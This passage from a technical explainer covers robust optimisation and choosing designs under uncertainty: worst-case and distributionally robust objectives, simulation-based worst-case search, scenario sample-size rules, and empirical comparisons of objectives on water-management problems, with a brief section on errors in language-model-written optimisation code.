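where E_Q is the average under distribution Q. If U contains one distribution, this is the average-value objective. If U contains every distribution, nature can make the drought certain, and this is maximin. Scarf's inventory problem lies between the two.

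Many other sets start from a baseline distribution P, usually estimated from data, and include every distribution within some distance of it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution Q from P is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio Q/P. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under P. Distributions in a set based on this divergence can only reweight outcomes that are possible under P. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn P into Q, so sets based on it can include distributions that give weight to outcomes nobody has observed.

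Simulation analysts use such sets when they can't collect more data. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, reweight the observed inputs in every way that the data make plausible. For each pair of designs, they calculate the largest difference in mean performance under these reweightings, then keep every design that might still be the best. In their experiments, this shortlist was smaller and contained the true best design more often than the shortlist from a method that assumed a family of input distributions.

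The tail average also fits this framework, as the lowest expected payoff when any scenario's probability can be multiplied by at most 1/β. For the worst half, β is 1/2, so any probability can at most double. Design B's expected payoff is then lowest with probability one half on the drought and one half on scenario 3, which again gives 57.5.

The tail average is one example of a general result. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called any measure with all four coherent. In terms of payoffs, they are:

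- raising a payoff never lowers the score;
- adding a fixed amount to every payoff raises the score by that amount;
- doubling every payoff doubles the score;
- the score for two positions held together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so diversifying never hurts.

The representation theorem says that a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expected result over some set of probability distributions. Coherent objectives are therefore the same as distributionally robust ones, even when their formulas don't mention a set of distributions. Mean minus λ standard deviations has every coherence property except monotonicity, so in general no set of distributions can reproduce it.

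The doubling property is the most debatable, since a town may be able to bear a risk but not one twice the size. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe the wider class of convex measures, which don't require it. A convex measure takes the largest expected loss over many distributions, after subtracting a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions.

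### Why a small set behaves like variance

A variance-based objective and a worst-case expectation nearly coincide when the uncertainty set is small. Let L be the loss, with mean μ and variance σ² under the baseline P. The worst case is the distribution Q that maximises the expected loss, subject to a Kullback–Leibler divergence from P of at most r.

Nature's best reply multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^{θL}. This shifts weight towards large losses, and θ sets how strongly. Define ψ(θ) = log E_P[e^{θL}]. Calculus then gives an expected loss of ψ′(θ) under Q and a divergence of θψ′(θ) − ψ(θ). For small θ, ψ(θ) is approximately μθ + σ²θ²/2, so

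expected loss ≈ μ + σ²θ, and divergence ≈ σ²θ²/2.

Nature uses the whole allowance, so σ²θ²/2 = r and θ = √(2r)/σ. Substituting this into the expected loss gives

worst expected loss ≈ μ + √(2rσ²).

Guarding against every distribution in a small ball of radius r is therefore approximately the same as adding √(2r) standard deviations to the mean loss, or subtracting them from the mean payoff. For design B and r = 0.02, the formula gives 67.5 − 0.2 × 13.46 = 64.8, and the exact answer is 64.7.

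*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proves this result and derives the next term, κ₃r/(3σ²), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The term is positive for losses with a long upper tail, so a loss that is occasionally enormous has a higher worst case than one would estimate from its variance alone. Lam also extends the formula to simulations that draw many inputs from one distribution, such as the wait of the hundredth customer in a queue. The variance in the formula then measures how strongly the expected cost depends on a single draw, which the analyst can estimate by simulation.

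The formula can be exact for a different measure of distance, the chi-square divergence. Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst expected loss equals μ + √(2r)σ unless the worst-case reweighting would have to give some outcome a negative probability. That would happen only if some loss were more than 1/√(2r) standard deviations below the mean. With λ = √(2r), this is also the limit beyond which lowering a loss further worsens the mean-variance score. The robust objective therefore differs from mean-variance only where mean-variance penalises improvements. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, point out that the robust version is coherent and, unlike a variance penalty, counts only the downside.

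In the water table, the two give the same result for design C until λ reaches √3 (about 1.73), when the chi-square ball becomes large enough to include a distribution in which the drought is certain.

| λ | C: mean − λ standard deviations | C: worst expected payoff over the ball | D on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 40 |
| 1.73 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 40 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 50.0 | 40 |

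A larger ball can't lower C's score below 50, because no distribution can make a design's expected payoff lower than its worst payoff. C's mean-variance score has no such floor, so it eventually drops below D's 40.

The link with variance also explains why a little robustness can reduce variance while barely raising the mean loss. In the squared-loss example, moving from the average-value choice of x = 1 to x = 1.1 raises the mean loss from 9 to 9.01 but cuts its variance by about 5%. This happens because the mean is flat near its minimum, while the variance is still decreasing there. *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) proves a general version of this result for the data used to choose the design. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) finds the same pattern on new data, with an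 effect on the mean almost ten times smaller than the effect on the variance.

As the chi-square ball grows, the robust choice in this example is x = 1 + 3λ until it reaches the minimax choice, x = 5, at λ = 4/3. At that radius the ball first includes the least favourable distribution, and the choice stays at 5 if the ball grows further. A planner can therefore end up with the full worst-case design without meaning to consider every distribution.

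### Where the resemblance ends

The variance approximation is less accurate for rare disasters. Suppose a failure has a loss of 1,000 and a probability of 0.001, and the loss is otherwise zero. The mean loss is 1 and the standard deviation is 31.6. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.01, the formula gives a worst expected loss of about 5.5, but the exact answer is 8.2, because the ball includes distributions with a failure probability as high as 0.0082. For a chi-square ball of the same radius, the formula's answer of 5.5 is exact. The choice between the two distances hardly matters for common, moderate losses, but here the Kullback–Leibler ball gives a worst expected loss about 50% higher.

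Lam's theorem also requires the probability of exceeding a given loss to fall at least exponentially as that loss grows. A lognormal loss fails this condition, although its variance is finite. Its worst-case expected value is infinite over any Kullback–Leibler ball, however small, so the worst-case objective cannot distinguish between designs that all have such losses.

Other sets don't lead to variance at all, even when they are small. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work out which kind of spread each set penalises. Their results, restated for payoffs, are:

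| What nature may do to the baseline probabilities | What a small set penalises |
|---|---|
| Reweight them within a Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball | Standard deviation |
| Move a limited total amount of probability between scenarios | Half the gap between the best and worst payoffs |
| Raise any probability by at most a small percentage | Best payoff minus the mean |
| Blend in a little of the tail average's worst distribution | Mean minus the tail average |
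| Shift outcomes a limited distance (Wasserstein) | The steepest drop in payoff as conditions change |

The third row describes a tail average with a share just below 1. This objective makes every bad scenario slightly more likely by taking probability from the best one, so the penalty depends on how good the best case is. In the water table, B overtakes A at a share of seven eighths because the objective ignores part of A's payoff of 100 in scenario 1. The drought's probability has risen only from 25% in the plain mean to about 29%. A planner who wants a tail average to respond mainly to disasters has to choose a small share.

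Optimising against a Wasserstein set can leave the decision unchanged. In an inventory problem, an extra unit of unmet demand or unsold stock costs the same whatever the order, as long as the order lies within the range of past demand. Every such order is therefore equally sensitive to changes in demand, and Gotoh and colleagues find that the robust order equals the ordinary one over a wide range of set sizes. They conclude that a decision that is robust by one measure can be fragile by another, sometimes more fragile than one made without considering uncertainty.

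The size of the set matters as much as its shape. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong made the radius inversely proportional to the number of observations, so that the best and worst cases over the set form a 95% confidence interval for the best achievable expected loss. This rule is accurate for large samples, but it produced sets that were too small when data were scarce, which is when a planner has most reason to want protection. With only 20 observations, the interval contained the true value about 75% of the time in a portfolio problem and 30% of the time in an inventory problem.

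## How is a worst case found when every evaluation is a simulation run?

The water-supply table lists every payoff, but an engineer with a simulator starts with an empty table and has to run a simulation to fill in each entry. Estimating a design's average payoff takes fairly little computing time, because the engineer can draw a new scenario for every run and average the results. Maximin requires the lowest payoff in each design's row, which an average over mixed scenarios doesn't reveal.

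### A search inside a search

The direct method is a nested search. An outer search proposes designs, and for each one an inner search looks for the scenario in which it performs worst. The design's performance in that scenario becomes its score. If the outer search tries 1,000 designs, the inner search tries 100 scenarios for each, and each combination needs 50 runs because the results are noisy, the total is five million runs. At an hour per run, one computer would need about 570 years.

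When the inner search is not thorough enough to find a design's worst scenario, the design is scored on its payoff in a milder one. That score is too high, so the design looks safer than it is.

The simplest way to reduce the number of simulation runs is to fix a list of scenarios in advance, so that the inner search only has to check those. The guarantee then covers only the listed scenarios. An adversarial search instead uses a second optimiser to look for scenarios with lower payoffs. It can find failures that nobody thought to list, but it may stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one.

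Co-evolution searches for good designs and worst-case scenarios at the same time. It evolves a population of each and scores every design by how it performs against the current scenarios. A scenario that exposed a weakness in one design can also be used to test the next. Hughes, Goerigk and Dokka (2020) point out in *Particle Swarm Metaheuristics for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* that co-evolution still takes many runs if every design gets a full search for its worst case, so users have to add simplifying assumptions.

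Stopping the inner search early saves runs without adding error, at least when the simulator has no noise. If the engineer already knows that design C scores at least 50 in every scenario, a single drought run in which B scores 45 is enough to reject B, whatever it scores in the other scenarios. An engineer who starts with C and then tries the drought first on every other design needs seven runs instead of sixteen to find the design with the best worst case.

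The largest-empty-hypersphere method, the source of the earlier example of two optima almost five units apart, stops early in this way. Its scenarios are small deviations from the intended design, so one bad result counts against every design close to it. The algorithm records the bad points and moves to the centre of the largest region that contains none. In the 2020 paper, Hughes and colleagues combined this idea with a swarm of candidate designs that share information as they move. The new method outperformed the older ones in almost 80% of test cases.

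### StableOpt, step by step

A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, fitted to the runs so far. The inner and outer searches can use the surrogate as often as needed, and the engineer saves the real runs for the combinations that matter most.

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called StableOpt that does this. Like the GP-MRO algorithm described earlier, it uses a Gaussian process, but it returns a single design instead of a lottery. The estimated payoff and margin of error for each design and scenario together make a range. Each round then has four steps:

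1. For each design, find the scenario with the lowest upper end of the range. This is the best worst case the design could still turn out to have.
2. Pick the design for which that figure is highest.
3. For that design, pick the scenario with the lowest lower end, where the design could do most badly.
4. Simulate that design in that scenario and update the ranges.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the design it has tried whose lowest lower end is highest.

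Here is an invented example with three of the water designs and two scenarios, after a few initial runs.

| Design | Range in scenario 1 | Range in the drought |
|---|---|---|
| A, lean | 95 to 105 | −10 to 70 |
| B, balanced | 75 to 85 | 35 to 55 |
| C, fortified | 50 to 60 | 40 to 60 |

Design A could still have a worst case as high as 70, compared with 55 for B and 60 for C, so the algorithm simulates A in the drought. The payoff is about 10, and A's range narrows to between 5 and 15. C now has the highest possible worst case, and a drought run narrows its range to between 47 and 53. B then has the highest, at 55, until a drought run narrows its range to between 42 and 48. If the budget ends here, the algorithm returns C, whose payoff is at least 47 in both scenarios. It has used one drought run on A, which looked best in ordinary conditions.

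StableOpt picks designs optimistically so that it doesn't discard a good design it knows little about, and it picks scenarios pessimistically so that each run tests a design in the scenario where it is most likely to fail. Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with versions that lacked one of these steps, on the two-variable function from the earlier example. After 100 noisy evaluations, the other algorithms tended to return points close to the ordinary optimum, where the worst case is poor, and StableOpt did much better on average over 100 repetitions.

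The algorithm has a guarantee like GP-MRO's. For very smooth functions, the number of runs needed grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the permitted error. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their proof uses functions with narrow valleys, which take many runs to find. This matters for safety because a failure that occurs only in a small range of conditions is such a valley. The guarantee assumes a known limit on how rough the function is. If a structure fails abruptly at some load, the surrogate's uncertainty range may stay narrow right up to that load.

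### The largest error a design can survive

StableOpt needs to know how large a disturbance to protect against. Often the engineer knows instead what performance is good enough. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, therefore fix a threshold t and look for the design that stays above it under the largest possible disturbance. The score of a design x is

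ρ(x) = the largest radius r such that f(x + δ) ≥ t for every disturbance δ shorter than r.

Suppose the payoff as a function of one design variable has a narrow spike that reaches 100 and a broad plateau at 60. With a threshold of 50, the best design is in the middle of the plateau, however high the spike is.

The MRSBO algorithm also fits a Gaussian process. In each round, it draws a set of random functions consistent with the runs so far. For each function, it traces the boundary where the payoff equals t, then finds the acceptable point farthest from that boundary and records the distance as its radius. The variation in these points and radii shows how uncertain the answer still is. The algorithm then runs the simulation where the result should reduce that uncertainty most. In practice, this is usually near the part of the boundary that limits the radius, and the algorithm often never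 simulates the design it recommends.

Kinnunen and colleagues tested MRSBO on five problems with two thresholds each, allowing 20 runs per design variable. In six of the ten tests, the recommended design's radius matched the best possible radius to two decimal places. AdveRS-2, a 2025 algorithm with the same objective, did slightly better than MRSBO in three tests. StableOpt did worse than MRSBO in all ten, but it has a different objective, since it maximises the worst payoff within a fixed radius and does not use the threshold. Both competitors had an advantage because they were given the correct radius in advance.

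On a function of six variables, where the competing methods were too slow to run, MRSBO beat an ordinary optimiser when the threshold was low. When the threshold was close to the function's maximum, the ordinary optimiser was more efficient, because the only acceptable designs were near the peak. MRSBO has no proof of convergence. The radius depends on the units of the design variables, so the engineer has to decide how many millimetres of error in one part are as serious as a degree of error in another.

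### How many random scenarios are enough?

If scenarios have probabilities, the engineer can test a design on a random sample of them. After N runs, the chance that the next scenario is worse than all the previous ones is 1/(N + 1), because all N + 1 scenarios come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the worst. After 59 runs, the chance is one in 60.

That chance is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, so it may be higher or lower for the sample actually drawn. Wilks's rule accounts for this variation with a confidence level. A random scenario avoids the worst 5% of outcomes with probability 0.95, so 59 independent scenarios all avoid it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the worst of 59 results is at least as bad as the 95th percentile of losses. With 58 runs, the probability of missing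 the tail would be 0.051, just above the 0.05 allowed. Covering the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many uncertain inputs the simulator has, which makes the rule attractive for large engineering codes. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the rule to nuclear engineering at the beginning of the 1990s. With one run per scenario, the rule accounts for both noise in the run and uncertainty about the scenario, so it bounds the results of single runs, not the average payoff in a scenario.

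The worst of 59 results is often well beyond the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested Wilks' rule of taking the worst of 59 results on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got 2.313, about 41% too high. Taking the second-worst of 93 results gives the same 95% confidence that the estimate is at or above the 95th percentile, and the estimate varies less between samples.

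The rule gives little information about rarer events. If a catastrophic drought has a probability of one in a thousand, 94% of samples of 59 scenarios won't include it, and the worst result in those samples won't show how bad it would be.

### Why a design chosen on the sample needs more runs

The 59-run rule assumes that the engineer chose the design before drawing the scenarios. Suppose instead that an optimiser compares 1,000 designs on the same 59 scenarios, and that every design fails in 5% of all possible scenarios. Each design has a 4.9% chance of passing all 59 tests, so about 48 would pass, and the optimiser would return one of these despite its 5% failure rate.

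For a finite list of 1,000 designs, the probability that at least one design with a failure rate above 5% passes all N tests is at most 1,000 × 0.95ᴺ, which falls below 5% at 194 runs per design. This bound works for any simulator, but it doesn't apply directly to designs that vary continuously, because there are infinitely many of them.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, solved the continuous case for convex problems. The optimiser finds the best design that meets a requirement in all N sampled scenarios. Let V be the probability that a new scenario breaks the requirement. Then

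P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N, and d is the number of quantities the optimiser sets. In a maximin problem, the requirement is that the payoff is at least v in every sampled scenario, and v itself is one of the d quantities. For a fixed design, v is the only one. With d = 1, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is Wilks's rule.

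The bound depends on d because in a convex problem, at most d of the sampled scenarios determine the solution, and removing any other scenario would leave the design unchanged. Suppose the problem is solved again with the new scenario added to the sample. The new scenario can break the old design only if it is one of the d or fewer that determine the new solution. Since any of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be the new one, the probability that it breaks the old design is at most d/(N + 1), compared with 1/(N + 1) for a fixed design.

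With nine design variables plus v, so that d = 10, the engineer needs 311 scenarios for the same 5% risk and 95% confidence, compared with 59 for a fixed design. Campi and Garatti prefer a much higher confidence, with a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. This takes 581 scenarios, compared with 225 for a fixed design. Lowering the risk adds many more scenarios than raising the confidence. At this higher confidence, reducing the risk from 5% to 1% takes 2,942 scenarios, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 29,513.

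Sometimes fewer than d scenarios determine the solution. For example, finding the smallest circle around a cloud of points means setting three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, but two points on opposite sides can be enough to determine it. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that solves a convex problem, counts the scenarios that determine the solution, and calculates a bound on the risk from that count. The bound is lower when fewer scenarios determine the solution.

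Most simulators aren't convex. Guarantees of this kind also exist for non-convex problems, but they are hard to compute, for reasons explained in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026). In a convex problem, the scenarios that determine the solution are usually those the design only just passes. In a non-convex problem, a scenario the design passes comfortably can also matter, because it ruled out a better design.

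One way to avoid these problems is to test the chosen design on new scenarios. The design is then fixed before the test, so the 59-run rule applies again whatever the shape of the problem. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) chooses a design on a moderate sample, checks it on fresh runs, and starts again if it fails. An engineer who does this should set a strict test, because each attempt gives a bad design another chance to pass.

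### Noise makes the worst case look worse

When each loss is an estimate, the largest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a design has ten equally bad scenarios, and the engineer estimates the loss in each with a standard error of 1. The largest estimate will overstate the true worst loss by about 1.5 on average. With 100 equally bad scenarios, the overstatement is about 2.5. An average over the same scenarios has no such bias. The bias is proportional to the standard error, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

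The bias is larger for designs that perform evenly across scenarios, which are often the ones a worst-case objective favours. Suppose the payoffs in the water table have a standard error of 5. Design B's drought payoff is far below its others, so its estimated worst case averages 45, which is correct. Design C has payoffs of 55, 55, 55 and 50, so any of the four might look worst by chance, and its estimated worst case averages about 48 instead of 50. C's lead over B therefore shrinks from 5 points to about 3.

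The engineer can check for this bias by running the apparently worst scenario again and using only the new results. The new estimate is unbiased for that scenario, but if another scenario is actually worse, it makes the design look too good. On average, the first estimate of the worst payoff is too low and the second is too high, so a large gap between them suggests that the design needs more runs.

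### Picking the best from a finite list

Ranking and selection is the problem of finding the best of a finite list of designs with as few simulation runs as possible. The usual version assumes that the input distributions are correct. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, instead use a finite set of plausible distributions and score each design by its worst mean performance over the set. This approach is a small version of distributionally robust optimisation, with each plausible distribution as a scenario.

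The engineer must also specify an indifference zone, the smallest difference between two designs' worst-case means that is worth detecting. The procedure then runs enough simulations to select, with a chosen probability, a design whose worst-case mean is within that distance of the best. Without this tolerance, telling two nearly equal designs apart could take an unlimited number of runs.

With k designs and m distributions, there are k × m combinations to simulate. Li, Wan and Hong (2025), in *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, prove that any procedure that is certain to eventually find the best design must keep sampling at least k + m − 1 of these combinations as the budget grows. These include the best design under every distribution and each other design under at least one. For 100 designs and 20 distributions, the minimum is 119 combinations out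 of 2,000.

Early stopping works for the same reason. One bad scenario is enough to reject a design, but to confirm that a design is best, the engineer has to check all of its scenarios. In the water table, k + m − 1 is seven, the number of runs in the noise-free search above.

Li, Wan and Hong also show that a simple procedure reaches this minimum. It simulates every combination once, then repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

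1. Find the scenario with the worst average result so far for each design, and the design whose worst average is best.
2. Simulate that leading design once in every scenario.
3. Simulate each other design once in its apparently worst scenario.

At the end, the procedure selects the design that ranked first most often. If the simulation noise is independent and normally distributed, the probability of selecting the wrong design falls exponentially as the number of simulation runs grows.

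The procedure can reject a design without finding its true worst scenario. Suppose a design has two scenarios that are both worse than the winner's worst case. If the worse of the two looks good in its early runs, the procedure may stop sampling it and reject the design because of the other one. In the water table, any scenario is enough to reject design D, since D scores 40 in all of them and C's worst score is 50. Only the drought can rule out A and B. An engineer who needs to report the worst case of a rejected design, for example to explain the decision to a regulator, has to simulate that design further.

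Liu, Gao and Lee (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Perspective on Robust Ranking and Selection*, object that the worst-case choice is too conservative when the worst case is unlikely. They treat each scenario as a separate objective and keep every design that no other design dominates. In the water table, this would discard D and leave A, B and C, so the planner would see their payoffs before choosing between average and worst-case performance. Their method also concentrates runs where a mistake is most likely. In a test with ten designs, ten scenarios and 20,000 runs, it had at least a 93% probability of identifying the right set, compared with 86% when every combination had the same number of runs.

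### When generated code optimises the wrong objective

Engineers can now describe a problem in words and have a language model write the mathematical model and the code to solve it, but the code may optimise something other than what they asked for. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 83 types of error that occur in such code, including replacing a worst-case or tail objective with an average, which it illustrates with a facility-location problem. The code runs normally and returns a sensible-looking design, so nothing warns the engineer that the objective has changed.

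The data come from 13 language models that each attempted the same 484 problems. Experts checked all 6,292 results and found errors in the objective in 92, or about 1.5%. That figure covers 18 types of objective error, so the worst case was replaced with an average in at most that share of results. This error may be more common among problems that call for a worst case, but the overall figure doesn't separate those out.

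Checking the answer isn't enough to catch these errors, because a worst-case objective and an average can give the same value on one set of data and different values on the next. For some models, up to 31.1% of results with the correct optimal value still contained an error in the formulation or the code.

OptArgus, the detector, compares the problem description, the mathematical model and the code. A coordinating agent sends each case to some or all of four specialist agents, which check the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. The objective specialist checks whether the formula matches the stated goal. The system then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. On the 6,292 results, OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.541 for objective errors, compared with 0.404 for a single language model given the same material. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of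 alarms that were correct. On 484 problems with correct code, OptArgus raised no false alarm on 85%, compared with 48% for the single model.

A score of 0.541 still means many mistakes, so an engineer who needs worst-case protection should also test the code directly. A small table in which the objectives favour different designs, like the water example, is enough for a first check. Code that maximises the worst payoff should return design C and a value of 50. If it returns A and 70, it is maximising the average instead.

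## How often does the objective change the chosen plan?

Finding a worst case takes far more simulation runs than finding an average, and the extra runs are wasted if both objectives lead to the same plan. The two objectives lead to different plans in the water table, but its payoffs are invented. Several research groups have each compared a range of objectives on one simulated problem, with results ranging from almost complete agreement to very different plans.

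### Three water systems and ten objectives

McPhail and colleagues calculated ten objectives for three water-planning problems. Each problem came with a list of plans from earlier work.

- In southern Adelaide, Australia, 72 plans combined desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes in different ways. The payoff was reliability, the share of years in which supply meets demand, in each of 125 scenarios.
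- At Lake Como in Italy, 19 policies set how much water the operator releases each day. Each policy had two payoffs in each of 28 climate scenarios, one for avoiding floods on the shore and one for meeting demand downstream.
- On the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine in the Netherlands, 11 plans for flood protection had two payoffs, for damage and for casualties, in each of 3,000 scenarios.

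For every pair of plans, they checked whether two objectives put the plans in the same order. Two objectives agree on a pair only if both rank the same plan higher or both rank the plans equally. The 72 Adelaide plans make 2,556 pairs, the 19 Como policies 171 and the 11 Rhine plans 55. The table gives the share of pairs on which two objectives agreed.

| Objectives compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Rhine, damage | Rhine, casualties |
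|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and mean-variance | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Average and Hurwicz | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and one-sided deviations | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |

Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so in four of the five columns the average and the worst case are close to interchangeable. This fits a rule that McPhail and colleagues proposed before testing it, that the objective matters less the more consistently one plan outperforms another across the scenarios. The Como policies came from an optimiser that had balanced flood control against irrigation in the historical climate. A policy that keeps the lake low should prevent floods in almost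 any climate, so its place in the flood ranking hardly depends on which scenarios the objective includes.

The Rhine figures probably overstate how often the objectives agree. McPhail and colleagues left out the cost of the plans because it rarely changed from one scenario to another. On damage alone, a plan with stronger defences is likely to do best in most scenarios. A planner who weighed the cost of those defences against the damage they prevent would face a choice more like the one between designs A and C, where the objectives disagree.

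Two objectives can rank most pairs of designs the same way and still put different designs first. In the water table, the average and minimax regret order five of the six pairs alike (83%), but the pair they reverse is A and B, the top two, so they lead to different choices. On Rhine damage, 98% agreement across 55 pairs means that the average and the worst case gave different orders for exactly one pair. The objective changed the chosen plan only if that pair was at the top of the ranking.

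The last row compares the average with one-sided deviations, which McPhail and colleagues call undesirable deviations. This measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in its worse half of scenarios. Both objectives sound reasonable, but they ranked the plans in nearly opposite orders for Como's irrigation payoff.

### A scenario that no plan can survive

Adelaide's 41% agreement is lower than two random rankings would give, which suggests a cause other than a difference in caution. McPhail and colleagues trace it to the worst scenario, in which many of the 72 plans had a reliability of zero. Maximin uses only that scenario, so it tied all of those plans, while the average still separated them, and each such pair counted as a disagreement. If ties explained all the disagreement, and the average never tied two plans, about 55 of the 72 plans would have had zero reliability in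 the worst scenario.

The same thing happens in the water table if it gains a fifth scenario, equally likely, in which every design scores 0.

| Objective | Choice with four scenarios | Choice with the fifth added |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A | A |
| Worst case | C | All four tie |
| Mean of the two worst | B | C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | B | A |
| Minimax regret | B | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | B | B |

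The average of every design falls by a fifth, and the order stays the same. Under maximin, all four designs now tie, including the dominated design D, because each has a worst score of zero. With a noisy simulator, the four estimates of zero would differ slightly, and maximin would choose whichever design had the luckiest runs. If D scored 1 in the fifth scenario and the others scored 0, maximin would choose D outright.

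When every design's worst payoff is zero, Hurwicz's rule ranks designs by their best payoff alone. It therefore chooses A, as the best-case objective does, although it is meant to be half-cautious. This seems to have happened in Adelaide, where the rule agreed with the best-case objective on 98% of pairs and with the worst-case objective on only 51%.

Scenarios in which all designs do equally badly don't affect minimax regret, because no design has any regret in them. In Adelaide, minimax regret agreed with the average on 95% of pairs.

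A planner who still wants a worst-case rule can break ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, which makes design C the choice again. Another option is to measure the size of the shortfall instead of reliability, because reliability is zero both for a plan that falls 1% short of demand every year and for one that delivers only half of it. The planner can also remove the scenario that causes the tie, but then has to defend the new list of scenarios.

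### When the optimiser builds the plans

McPhail and colleagues ranked existing plans, whereas an optimiser creates plans and uses the objective to guide each step of the search. *Solving the robustness puzzle*, by Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, compared the two approaches using six objectives: best case, Hurwicz, average, mean-variance, one-sided deviations and worst case.

The two reservoirs were Lake Como and a proposed dam on the upper Adelaide River, near Darwin in Australia's far north. At the dam, a small neural network sets each day's release based on conditions such as the inflow, and the optimiser adjusts the network's parameters. The optimiser tries to minimise both the share of days on which the release falls short of demand and the share on which the water level is below 18 metres. At Como, the optimiser also sets the range of lake levels within which the operator may choose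 the release. Each reservoir had one set of similar scenarios for the 2030s and one set of widely differing scenarios for the 2080s.

The usual approach, ranking afterwards, optimises the policy for each scenario separately, then scores all the resulting policies across every scenario with the chosen objective. The direct approach uses the objective as the score inside an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and creates new ones from the best.

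Direct optimisation generally gave robustness scores at least as good as ranking afterwards. For the dam, the gain was trivial in the 2030s and clearer in the 2080s. At Lake Como, where three goals competed, it had no clear advantage. In the 2080s scenarios there, it improved flood control and prevention of low lake levels but worsened downstream shortages.

Using one-sided deviations changed the result completely. At the dam, optimising that objective directly produced policies with a supply deficit close to 1, so they failed to meet demand on almost every day. A policy that always fails has the same result in every scenario, so it never falls below its own median and gets a perfect score. The same problem appears in the water table, where the deviations add up to 80 for A, 30 for B, 5 for C and 0 for D, so an optimiser would choose D.

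Mean-variance also did badly at the dam. The policies it produced directly left demand unmet far more often than those it picked from the pool, especially in the 2080s, because a variance penalty can favour a design that is uniformly poor. Huang and colleagues recommend that risk-neutral planners optimise the average or Hurwicz's rule directly, and that cautious planners optimise the worst case. They would use the two spread-based objectives only to rank policies that already perform well.

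In McPhail and colleagues' lists, by contrast, mean-variance agreed with the average on at least 95% of pairs. The two findings are compatible because every plan on those lists had already been through an optimiser that selected for performance, so the lists probably contained no design like D that the variance term would have favoured. A search that starts from scratch can find D, and will if D scores well enough.

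The average and the worst case can also agree only because the list of options leaves out those on which they would differ. Suppose that in the earlier squared-loss example, where the unknown is usually 0 but occasionally 10, the list contains only x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected losses are 10, 9.25 and 9, and the worst losses are 100, 90.25 and 81, so both objectives rank the options the same way and x = 1 is best on each. If any x is allowed, minimising the average loss still gives x = 1, but minimising the worst loss gives x = 5.

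Lists built by optimising for one scenario at a time can also omit a design that some objectives would choose. In the water table, such a list would contain only A and C, because B is not the best design in any scenario. Yet minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and the mean of the two worst payoffs all choose B from the full table. Huang and colleagues point out more generally that ranking candidates afterwards can't guarantee the most robust plan, because the candidates were generated by optimising for something else. High agreement between objectives on a list is therefore weak evidence that they would agree in a search.

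### Lake operators, carbon budgets and a rover

An earlier study by two of McPhail's co-authors examined how the choice of objective affects predictions of Lake Como's performance. The lake's operator stores snowmelt for the summer irrigation season. With warming, the snow melts earlier, so the operator has to hold more water for longer and accept a higher flood risk. To predict how the lake will fare, an analyst therefore has to assume the operator's attitude to risk, which means the objective is used to describe how the operator decides as well as to recommend a plan. The study compared maximin, the best case, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and the average. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary, an analyst who picks a rule that doesn't match the operator's real preferences is liable to underestimate how well the system will perform.

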